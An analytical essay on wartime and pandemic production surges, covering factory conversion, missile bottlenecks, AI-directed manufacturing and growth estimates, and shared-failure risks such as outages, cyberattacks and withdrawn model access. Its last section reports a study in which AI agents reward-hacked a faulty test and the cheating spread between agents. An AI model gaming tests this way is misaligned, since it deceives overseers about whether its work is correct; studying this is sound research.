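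Small workshops may be the network's most promising members. Schadlow and Dressler say that small and medium-sized manufacturers typically use only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, compared with about 80 percent at larger ones. A workshop at 25 percent could in theory make four times as much, but probably not at once, because it is unlikely to employ people to run machines that stand idle three quarters of the time. Congress has ordered a national registry of manufacturers because the government has no full list of what American factories can make. Edwards (2026) reported in *SBA, DOW Launch Smaller War Plants Commission* that the Defense Department and the Small Business Administration set up the commission in August 2026 to support small manufacturers.

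Older reserve schemes suggest that patriotism will not be enough to keep firms involved. McGinn and colleagues studied an agreement that gives the military access to commercial cargo ships in wartime. In return, members get priority for military cargo in peacetime, and many receive direct payments. An earlier scheme went unused in the Gulf War because it was too slow and exposed shipping companies to financial risk. A similar agreement for fuel tankers lapsed in 2013, largely because its weak incentives had attracted few companies. Manufacturers have even more reason to hesitate, because they could permanently lose customers by converting their factories.

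### Contracts with switches

McGrath and colleagues propose writing conversion into contracts before a war. Their "switches" are agreed actions that the government can trigger on the first day of the war. For example, a contract for 100 spare parts a month might also fix the price and starting date for 300 a month, and name a second factory that already has the drawings and a licence to use them. The government could then raise production with one notice instead of opening negotiations.

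To decide which switches to prepare, planners simulate a war in detail, including individual flights, weapons fired, parts that break and repairs. The simulation calculates how many of each item the military would need over time, and the planners compare those needs with stocks and current production. McGrath and colleagues expect forces to fight mainly with existing stocks for the first 60 to 90 days, so the switches have to produce results by the time those stocks run low.

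An agreement made in peacetime could bring a large gain even if the factory works no faster, because it can avoid the contracting cycle. McGinn and colleagues put the typical length of that cycle at 120 days. In the worked example of the drug shortage, where hospitals fall short by 80 crates a week, a delay of that length adds about 1,370 crates to the shortfall.

Legal preparation can save time too. American competition law limits how far rival firms can plan production together. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders first and pay for new capacity, can exempt firms from these limits through voluntary agreements. The government first authorised one for pandemic supplies in August 2020, after the severe shortages of that spring. McGinn and colleagues conclude that it came too late for anyone to use it fully.

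If the second factory has no tools or its drawings are out of date, the notice to switch will not result in any parts. McGrath and colleagues therefore recommend regular exercises with industry. But someone must have the authority to act on the results. More than 100 wargames and exercises since 2019 have exposed the same weaknesses in military logistics without leading to binding decisions on resources. The paper's working group could not establish who in government is responsible for planning the mobilization of the whole economy.

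### Missiles after the war in Iran

The 2026 war in Iran left the United States short of several important missiles, so they are a hard test for factory conversion. *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months. Missiles ordered in December 2026 would begin to arrive between January 2029 and March 2031.

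The Defense Department has signed agreements of up to seven years to raise missile production. It plans to increase capacity for the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor that Patriot air-defence batteries fire, from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. It also plans to increase capacity for the interceptors used by THAAD, another missile-defence system, from 96 a year to 400. Under these plans, PAC-3 MSE capacity would double about every 28 months, whereas production of N95 masks doubled about every four months in 2020.

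Slow growth in production leaves a large shortfall. If the military needs 2,000 PAC-3 missiles a year from now on, and production rises in a straight line from 600 to 2,000 over four years, the military will end up 2,800 missiles short, which is more than four years of output at the current rate.

Conversion plays little part in these plans. Lockheed Martin, which makes the PAC-3, is building a new centre in Arkansas to speed up production, and other established contractors are expanding their own sites. *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (Oliverio, September 2026) reported that the department had given contractors 21 days to send ideas for faster production and had not published their answers.

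Solid rocket motors account for part of the delay, because a car plant has no safe place to mix and cast their propellant. Northrop Grumman and L3Harris still dominate American production, and the newer firms entering the business also need specialised plants. Anduril opened one in Mississippi in August 2025 and expected to reach a rate of up to 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026.

Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, are an even harder limit. Missile guidance systems need magnets made from them. CSIS puts China's share at 69 percent of rare-earth mining, nearly 90 percent of processing and over 90 percent of magnet manufacturing. China restricted exports in April and October 2025, then agreed that November to suspend the restrictions for a year. *'On par with what the DoD pursued during the Cold War'* (Lin, November 2026) reported that American companies were still short of rare earths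 and that filling planned mineral reserves would take years.

American production of rare-earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tons in 2022 to 8,900 tons in 2025. But magnet factories are still needed to turn these materials into magnets, and an ordinary manufacturer cannot take up mining or magnet-making just by changing its tools, so a country with thousands of machine shops whose owners are willing to convert could still lack the magnets for its missiles.

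Supporters of conversion can answer that ordinary factories became hard to convert to weapons production partly because the military stopped buying from ordinary firms. According to the White House, companies that made only weapons received about 5 percent of spending on major weapon systems before a wave of mergers began in 1993. They now receive 60 percent, and commercial firms outside aerospace and defence receive 9 percent. A commercial manufacturer that has never sold to the military will struggle to start in an emergency. Regular small orders in peacetime would help, but they would not secure the supply of motors and magnets.

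### Whether cheaper designs would help

It is better to design weapons that ordinary factories can make. Designers can accept a shorter range or a less capable sensor in exchange for common parts and simpler assembly. CSIS reports that the Air Force hopes to buy nearly 27,000 cruise missiles over five years at $218,000 each. The Navy wants an air-launched missile for about $300,000, a fifteenth of the price of its long-range anti-ship missile.

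The Defense Department plans to buy many more such weapons. Munitions costing less than $600,000 make up 49 percent of the units in its fiscal 2027 request and are projected to make up over 70 percent in fiscal 2031. Reuters' *Pentagon strikes agreements with defense firms on containerized missiles* (2026) describes the department's agreements with four companies that could provide more than 10,000 cheap missiles over three years, starting in 2027. The department planned to start buying test missiles in June 2026.

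So far these are mostly plans. CSIS notes that the lower-cost replacements for munitions used in Iran are not yet in production. A low target price does not prove that a car-parts maker could build the missile, since a specialist firm may have found a cheaper method. The department could test the argument by giving the drawings to a commercial factory that has never made weapons and measuring how long it takes to deliver a working batch.

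A cheap, simple cruise missile can hit a ship or a warehouse, but it can't stop an incoming ballistic missile, and CSIS is most concerned about stocks of the interceptors that can. Simple weapons can face shortages too, because drones also use rare-earth magnets in their electric motors. Cheaper designs would still let a country save its best missiles for the targets that require them, so those scarce missiles would last longer.

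### Which products convert quickly

The record suggests that the time needed varies widely by product. The table combines results from 2020 with current plans and lead times, so its rows are only roughly comparable.

| Product | Main difficulty for an ordinary factory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth masks | Very little | Weeks |
| N95 masks | Filter fabric and approval | Sixfold output within a year |
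| Ventilators | Design data, many parts and certification | About five months at the best converted plants |
| Cheap drones | Magnets and other imported parts | 300,000 planned within about two years |
| Guided missiles | Rocket motors, magnets, explosives and testing | 25 to 51 months from order to delivery |

Factories can switch to a new product in weeks when they already have the right machines, the product can be made from common materials, and a faulty unit causes little harm. Conversion takes months when the factory needs new tools and regulators have to test the result. It takes years when an essential input comes from a specialised plant that must be built first. These conditions matter more than the number of parts. TRW's car plant could make a circuit card for a fighter aircraft because the card was similar to products the plant already made.

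Conversion is therefore more promising for parts than for whole weapons. McGinn and colleagues also expect component production to be the easiest to bring into the new network. Commercial factories could make brackets, housings and circuit boards, while specialists concentrate on motors and explosives.

Converting ordinary factories would raise missile output only if the supply of specialised parts also increased. Suppose a country has enough of every part for 600 missiles a year, and converted factories double the supply of everything except rocket motors. It can still make only 600 missiles a year. If it had stored 600 extra motors before the war, it could make 1,200 missiles in the first year. The most useful reserve for a country that relies on conversion may be a stock of the few parts that its ordinary factories cannot make.

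## The case for letting AI direct production

Reserve plants and converted factories both need skilled labour and coordination among many suppliers. Advocates of AI direction see these as the main limits on emergency production and expect AI to supply both. Training ten thousand machinists takes years, but once software can plan a machinist's work, that many workshops can start using it on the same day.

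Saville (2026), in *The hidden bottleneck holding back American manufacturing isn’t machines — it’s knowledge*, argues that the bottleneck is usually the person running the machine, who has built up the necessary knowledge one job at a time. Saville heads CloudNC, which sells AI software for machining, and so has a commercial interest in this argument.

Inexperienced staff were only part of the problem at the Bayview vaccine plant, though. Managers also ignored warnings they already had, and better advice does not help managers who do that.

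### From directed workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make the most ambitious version of the argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a "rough research note". Forethought, which published it, is a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar define an industrial explosion as growth that speeds up because factories build more and better factories. They expect it to begin once AI can do most cognitive work, and to go through three stages.

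In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI system follow what they do. The system could advise each worker in real time, improve methods across the factory and adjust plans for large projects as conditions change. This requires no new robots, so it could spread fairly quickly if workers and regulators accepted it.

Human workers can only become so efficient, and Davidson and Hadshar expect that limit to create demand for the second stage, fully autonomous robot factories. A network of these factories would make parts for machines that make further parts, until together they could reproduce everything in the network without any single robot having to copy itself.

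The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger structures. Small things are quicker to build, and fruit flies can double their numbers in days, so Davidson and Hadshar put the fastest plausible doubling time at days or weeks. This stage is much more speculative than the other two, and a government can't base an emergency plan on it.

### The tenfold estimate

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs, then round the result from 12 to 10. According to the paper's summary, this increase could come "within a few years".

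That would be extraordinarily fast. The Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, makes about 20 times what it did in 1989 with roughly the same number of workers, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*, but this took more than 35 years and a lot of new machinery.

The factor for workers comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. To double output, AI would have to bring everyone up to the top of that range. Some of the difference is knowledge, which software can pass on, but some is strength, dexterity and practice, which it can't. On an assembly line, the speed of the line also limits what even the fastest worker can produce.

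The factor for firms is the largest and seems the least well supported. Davidson and Hadshar base it on evidence that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates a much smaller gain in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026). In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 percent more output from each unit of input than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things that AI could plausibly improve, such as management and workers' education. The rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. Closing a third of a 50 percent gap would raise output by about 17 percent, compared with 200 percent for a factor of 3.

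The last factor assumes that AI has already made a great deal of office work unnecessary. If a pandemic began next year, most of the people who do that work would still have their jobs. New workers would also need machines. They could use existing ones at night and at weekends, so this factor might still be well above 1, but only where machines are now idle at those times.

Multiplying the factors also counts some gains twice, because good management includes training workers well. Suppose instead that advice raises output per worker by 30 percent, better management adds 17 percent, and the factory workforce grows by 50 percent. Output then rises by a factor of 1.3 × 1.17 × 1.5, or about 2.3. Davidson and Hadshar could reply that AI may go beyond the best human practice, which would justify a higher figure. But a tenfold rise in output would still need about ten times the materials, such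 as vials, and AI can't make up for a shortage of those by directing workers better.

### How quickly robots could multiply

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year. They assume today's physical technology and cheap AI that can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies.

American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of 2 to 4, to between about six months and a year.

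The other estimate starts from how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average person's productivity would do work worth about $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Because factories also take time to build, Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

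Neither method is precise, and the note's appendix ends with a looser figure of "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that factories would have about 5.5 million industrial robots installed by 2026. At the recent pace, that total would reach 11 million after six more years, compared with 352 million if it doubled every year.

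MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a more cautious example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, based on construction times. They put the lead time for power stations and high-tech factories at one to three years. If automated factories could reproduce themselves in two years, and three quarters of them worked on doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

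### Binder's input-output calculation

These estimates group all factories and robots together, whereas Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses separate figures for each industry. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such an AI could also operate robots, so factories would no longer depend on the supply of workers.

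The calculation uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilize again. Binder combines the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, with data on the equipment and buildings each industry uses. The mathematician John von Neumann had already shown how to find the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow.

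Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year. With construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. If it reinvested half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of its output and because extra factories are of little use without workers to run them.

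Binder's technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), adds the obstacles one at a time. The table gives its results for plants that run around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing have a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
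| Equipment takes 1 month to install and buildings 6 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume nearly half of output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The 20-month figure is shorter than the one in the last row, apparently because it leaves out building delays. Binder's article also plays down the cost of robots, stating that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, such an increase lengthens the doubling time in the second row from about 11 months to 18. That is a sizeable slowdown, though growth would still be very fast by any historical standard.

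### A two-sector example

The method is easier to follow with two industries than with 402, so suppose one makes machines and the other makes materials. Making a machine uses up 0.4 units of materials, and making a unit of materials uses up 0.1 units. A factory needs 1 machine in place to make one machine a year, and 1.5 machines to make one unit of materials a year. Machines never wear out, and nobody consumes anything.

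The growth rate follows from one equation:

x = Ax + gBx

Here x is the list of yearly outputs, A contains the materials each industry uses up, B contains the machines each industry needs in place, and g is the growth rate. The equation means that everything the economy makes is either used up in production or added to its stock of machines.

In a simple example, an economy makes 900 machines a year. It also has to make 400 units of materials a year, of which 360 go into the machines and 40 into making materials. The machine industry needs 900 machines in place and the materials industry needs 600, so the economy adds 900 machines a year to a stock of 1,500. Its growth rate, g, is therefore 900/1,500, or 0.6 a year. With continuous growth, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by g, or 0.693/0.6, which is 1.16 years.

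Now suppose that each machine takes a year to deliver and install. The machines that start work today left the factory a year ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^g. The equation for growth becomes:

g = 0.6/e^g

The solution is about 0.40, which raises the doubling time to 1.73 years. The factories are as productive as before, but a year's worth of machines is always waiting to start work.

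Delays also reduce the benefit of better technology, because they hold an economy back more the faster it could otherwise grow. If every machine were twice as productive, the doubling time would fall from 1.16 years to 0.58 without a delay, but only from 1.73 years to 1.09 with the one-year delay. Binder makes the same point in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, which estimates that better use of existing methods could bring doubling times down to between four and eight months. Some building times have a physical minimum, because concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure and living cells need time to grow.

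In the same example, if the government took half the new machines to make ventilators, only 450 a year would be left for growth, and the doubling time, assuming no delay, would rise from 1.16 years to 2.31. A country in a crisis wants both more emergency goods and more machines to make them, but making more of one leaves fewer machines to make the other.

### Why the first doubling takes years

A doubling time of one year applies to an economy that already consists mostly of industries that make machines, metals and buildings, and no present economy does. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output and would have to reach about 17 percent, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*.

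Binder models the growth of an automated economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026), using energy production as the best single measure of its size. Even with full automation and full reinvestment, energy production takes 4.3 years to double if plants keep their present working hours and 2.4 years if they run day and night. Construction delays and realistic saving rates bring the estimate to roughly four to five years. The next doubling takes about half as long, because by then the economy has the right mix of industries. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years.

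All these times start on the day AI and robots can do every job. If a pandemic began that same day, Binder's figures imply that total production would still be years from doubling when the pandemic's outcome was decided.

The production of one good can grow much faster than the whole economy. In the same model, the output of machinery and metals doubles in months because it starts so small. American mask makers increased output that fast in 2020 without such AI. So production of vaccines or masks could surge quickly even if the economy's first doubling is slow. Binder's headline figure gives little idea of how quickly, because that depends on each product's own materials, tools and approvals.

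Binder also tested whether the economy could grow faster by breaking up and reusing its existing buildings and equipment. In the model, this brought the first doubling of energy production forward by a few months at most, even with an unrealistically high share of the old assets recovered. Most of those assets are either in use or things like houses, which don't help build factories. The result suggests that conversion would do little to speed up growth across a whole economy, but it has little bearing on whether a car-parts plant can make medical pumps.

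A long war is different. American plans to expand missile production already run to 2030, so four or five years may be soon enough.

### Tasks that resist automation

Economists broadly accept that full automation would bring very fast growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several lines of research and concludes that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Economists disagree much more about whether full automation is likely and what would happen if automation were only partial.

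Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. They call the tasks that lag behind "weak links". Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* similarly finds that the supply of essential human work limits growth until machines can do the whole job.

Binder's answer is that people whose jobs disappear can do the tasks that remain. This depends on how easily workers can change jobs. If a factory has 100 workers spread evenly over 20 tasks and AI takes over 19 of them, 95 workers are freed. If they can all learn the remaining task, output can rise 20-fold without more workers. But if that task is certifying sterile vaccine and none of them qualifies for two years, output does not rise during that time. Binder is probably right over a decade, but in a pandemic the weak-links view seems the better guide.

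Physical tasks may be the last that AI takes over. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name partly from an old observation that calculation is easier to automate than handling objects. In its numerical example, computing power grows by about 22 percent a year, and AI takes over a cognitive task after about 11.5 years and a physical one after about 92. The long gap comes from the assumption that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would shrink from about 80 years to about 23. The example is therefore a weak basis for a forecast, but it shows how AI could direct human workers long before it replaced them.

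*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine arguments against explosive growth, defined as growth of more than 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the difficulty of physical tasks one of the more compelling arguments, but they judge that neither it, regulation nor physical bottlenecks are likely to prevent explosive growth. Even so, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They cite China as a precedent for sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, which doubles an economy in about seven years. Binder's estimate is several times faster and depends on removing the need for workers, which no country has done.

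In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Vasco Grilo (2026) accepts that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks it gives very little information about how likely one is. The complaint is fair, because Binder assumes that AGI exists, and wrote in August 2026 that attempts to automate even Binder's own job had failed.

### Adoption, regulation and machine tools

Firms may be slow to adopt AI even when it works. Binder replies that a few years' delay hardly matters compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, which might be 2030 or 2050. This is reasonable in a forecast of long-run growth, but the delay matters to a health ministry, because a factory that has not installed and tested the software before a pandemic probably won't have it working in time to help.

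Regulation raises a similar problem. In an interview for Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder argued that competition would make restraint unstable, since a country that held back would fall behind one that did not. As a precedent, Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's attempt from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers took both abroad, and the bans achieved little.

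These replies are about whether rules can stop growth permanently, but in an emergency even a short delay is harmful. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay. It also leaves out the queues for goods such as transformers, because it doesn't count an order backlog as building time. Both choices make sense for an economy that has been growing for years, but a country buying equipment in the first month of a war has to wait behind earlier orders.

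The shortage of machine tools is harder to answer, and Binder concedes it. Machine tools cut and shape metal parts, including the parts of other machines, and there are too few of them to build robots quickly at first. Saville instead stresses a growing shortage of people to operate computer-controlled machine tools. Both may be right, with operators the first limit and machines the next. If skilled operators are lacking, AI could help small workshops run the machines that now stand idle most of the time. Once those machines were in use, the workshops and other manufacturers would all need more machine tools.

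### During an emergency and before it

In the first weeks of an emergency, AI could do the work that mainly involves handling information. Besides forecasting and scheduling, it could find substitute suppliers, adapt drawings to a factory's machines and guide new workers through unfamiliar jobs.

The drug shortage from the first section, in which new lines took 12 weeks to start and unmet demand came to 880 crates, gives a rough idea of how much AI could help. Suppose that planning took four of those weeks and AI cut that to one, and that better schedules raised the growth in weekly output from 10 crates to 15. Unmet demand would fall by about 40 percent, to about 530 crates, without any new machines. More than half the shortage would remain because the lines would still take nine weeks to start.

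AI direction would sometimes save no time. The maker of fuel pumps in the previous section trained its staff while it waited for approved plastic, so AI that made the training unnecessary would not bring the first medical pump forward. But if the firm had prepared everything except the training, AI that halved the training time would bring the first pump forward from week 6 to week 3. AI direction is therefore most useful to a country that has already prepared its factories and stored the materials that take longest to obtain.

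The larger gains would come from using AI in the years before an emergency. It could help engineers write and simulate conversion plans for thousands of factories, which would cost too much if people had to do all the work. It might also make reserve plants cheaper to keep. They are expensive largely because their staff need regular practice to maintain their skills, which software does not need. The owner would still have to make test batches, since seals, sensors and suppliers can fail without anyone noticing.

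Economic growth would help too. An emergency response that would take 20 percent of today's industrial output would take only 5 percent after output had doubled twice, and a country might manage it without building anything new. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, which would also give great power to whoever controlled the machines.

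## The case that AI direction creates single points of failure

Critics of AI direction mostly accept that it could raise output, but they object that it would make factories that used to run separately depend on the same system. If fifty drug plants take their schedules from one AI model on one company's cloud, that model is a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops the whole system. Sharing it also exposes the plants to common-cause failure, in which several units fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw.

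The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little spare time or capacity for catching errors. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) of the research organisation RAND expects "normal AI accidents" because AI agents, which act on their own, will work at high speed inside such systems. Surge production leaves even less slack, because factories running day and night use up the stocks and spare hours that would normally absorb a mistake.

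An emergency also makes the AI more likely to fail. An enemy can choose when to attack a factory's software, and the first week of a war is an obvious time. In a pandemic, hospitals, ministries and manufacturers may need the same cloud service at once, while the people who maintain it are falling ill.

Jackson argues that countries should judge AI by its benefits minus the losses from accidents, rather than avoid it. In one illustration, a country that adopts AI late but has accident losses 5 percent lower than the first adopter's eventually overtakes it. The figures are invented, and the result depends on accident losses being close to the benefits. If AI brought large gains and few accidents, the first adopter's lead would matter more.

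### How a shared controller changes the odds

Suppose ten plants each make a tenth of a country's vaccine, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing during an emergency from a local cause such as a fire. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. The chance that more than half fail is about one in 360,000.

Now suppose one AI controller runs all ten plants, and has a 1 percent chance of failing and stopping them all. The chance of losing everything is:

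P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

Here c is the chance that the controller fails, p the chance that a single plant fails, and n the number of plants. With these numbers the second term is negligible, so P is about 1 percent. Building more plants no longer helps, because a hundred plants on the same controller would still have the same 1 percent chance of stopping together.

Average output can still rise. Without AI, the ten plants make 0.95 of their normal output on average. If AI adds 30 percent while it works, and the controller works 99 percent of the time, the average becomes 1.3 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 1.22. The gain would disappear only if the controller failed about 23 percent of the time. A planner who cares only about the average should install it, but one who cannot risk having no vaccine should refuse it unless the plants have a fallback.

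Which planner is right depends on the product. Hospitals can get by with 5 percent less of an antibiotic by postponing some operations, but not with none. A five-week stop in a four-year missile build-up loses about five weeks' output, which may be tolerable. Binder's forecast of an economy that doubles every year is also about long-run growth, which a five-week stop would delay by little more than five weeks.

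The drug shortage from the first section shows the harm a stop could do in a shorter emergency. Hospitals fall short by 80 crates a week, and AI direction cuts total unmet demand from 880 crates to about 530. If the AI failed and delayed the new production lines by five weeks, unmet demand would rise to about 930 crates, slightly more than without AI. A delay of a little over four weeks would cancel the gain. If the same AI also ran the factories already making the drug, and they produced 120 crates a week, a stop of less than two weeks would cancel it.

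The 1 percent figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured how often an AI controller would fail in an emergency. Raising it to 10 percent lowers average output to 1.11, still well above 0.95, but leaves a one-in-ten chance of no output. Past failures of shared systems show how such a stop could happen and how long it might last.

### A faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed Windows computers. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file was live for only 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that the file affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, yet disrupted hospitals and airlines. A supplier can therefore be a single point of failure even if it serves only a very small share of the world's computers, provided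 those computers do essential work.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a new type of detection rule, which expected 21 inputs, and the program on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type worked because they accepted anything as the 21st input. The new file included a rule that needed an actual value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

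CrowdStrike had tested the rule type and used it several times without trouble. The new file also passed the company's automatic check, which was built on the false assumption that the program would supply all 21 inputs. The same could happen if an AI model wrote a factory's schedule and another copy of the model inspected it, because both copies could rely on the same false assumption.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* describes the repair as slow and manual, with IT staff needing physical access to machines. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99 percent of the affected program's usual installations were back online. A factory controller could take longer to restore, since engineers might also have to clear half-made batches and check the equipment before restarting.

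Several American systems failed within six days in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reported that Microsoft 365 was down for nearly 24 hours because of a bug in a July update. The aviation regulator grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, and the transport secretary blamed a contractor's routine maintenance. Officials found no evidence that the failures were connected, and none of the companies or agencies called its own failure an attack. Most of the failures happened during changes or repairs.

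AI may increase the number of such changes, because it helps people find software flaws that suppliers have to fix. By mid-November 2026, the year's count of published flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Lichtenberg notes that the number of flaws needing urgent repair has not grown much, so the danger has not doubled. But any repair, urgent or not, can break a working system.

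### Intrusion

A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped factories for longer than the CrowdStrike failure stopped most computers. The company shut down its systems at the start of September to contain the attack and began gradually restarting production on 8 October, about five weeks later. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses major cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the British economy 1.9 billion pounds and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many were suppliers that lost orders from their main customer even though their own computers still worked.

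AI did not run those factories, so the case shows that ordinary business software can already stop a manufacturer. AI direction could make the problem larger by putting many companies on the same system. Besides shutting plants down, an intruder who controlled the AI's schedule could send scarce materials to the wrong plants for weeks, and managers might mistake the result for an ordinary shortage.

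Attackers also use AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI warned on 5 December 2026 that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several sectors of critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. The US cybersecurity agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI did not say which American agencies had been targeted, and its warning does not show that AI has stopped a factory. But it suggests that a country planning AI-directed production should expect attacks from the first day.

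The FBI's advice includes automatic containment of attacks and human approval of payments, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. A factory could adopt both, using automatic containment to cut off an infected system before a person has read the alarm, and requiring human approval for commands that are hard to reverse, such as discarding a batch. But Jaguar Land Rover's shutdown was also a form of containment, and a factory that can contain an attack only by stopping everything gives attackers much of what they want.

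### Withdrawal of access

A model can also be withdrawn while it is working normally. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received an American government order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check every user.

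The government feared that someone could bypass the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do. Anthropic replied that the only weakness it had seen was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. A factory manager using the model would have lost access to it that evening regardless of who was right.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that access began returning the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government had already let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos the week before.

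The interruption lasted 19 days for most customers, which is shorter than the four-week delay that cancels AI's gain in the drug example. Anthropic's other models also stayed available, so a prepared factory could have switched to one of them. Without that preparation, a factory would have had to test the substitute first, because a manufacturer of sterile drugs can't put an untested controller in charge of a production line.

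The government could do the same again. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and that some European lawmakers called America's power to shut off access a "kill switch". Fear of misuse is likely to be greatest in a war or a pandemic, so a government might withdraw a model just when foreign factories needed it most. Even a domestic weapons factory could lose its AI supplier. According to Bove, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

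### Errors that spread between agents

AI could also cause a shared failure without stopping any factory. Many agents may work on one production plan and read each other's work, so a bad practice could spread among them while output appears normal.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether this happens. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the grading to get a passing score. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of which had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code designed to pass it.

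When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Some agents needed little encouragement to start cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this.

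The cheats still spread after they were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 percent to 68 percent.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nobody marked any work as accepted. On Vaid's instructions, one agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

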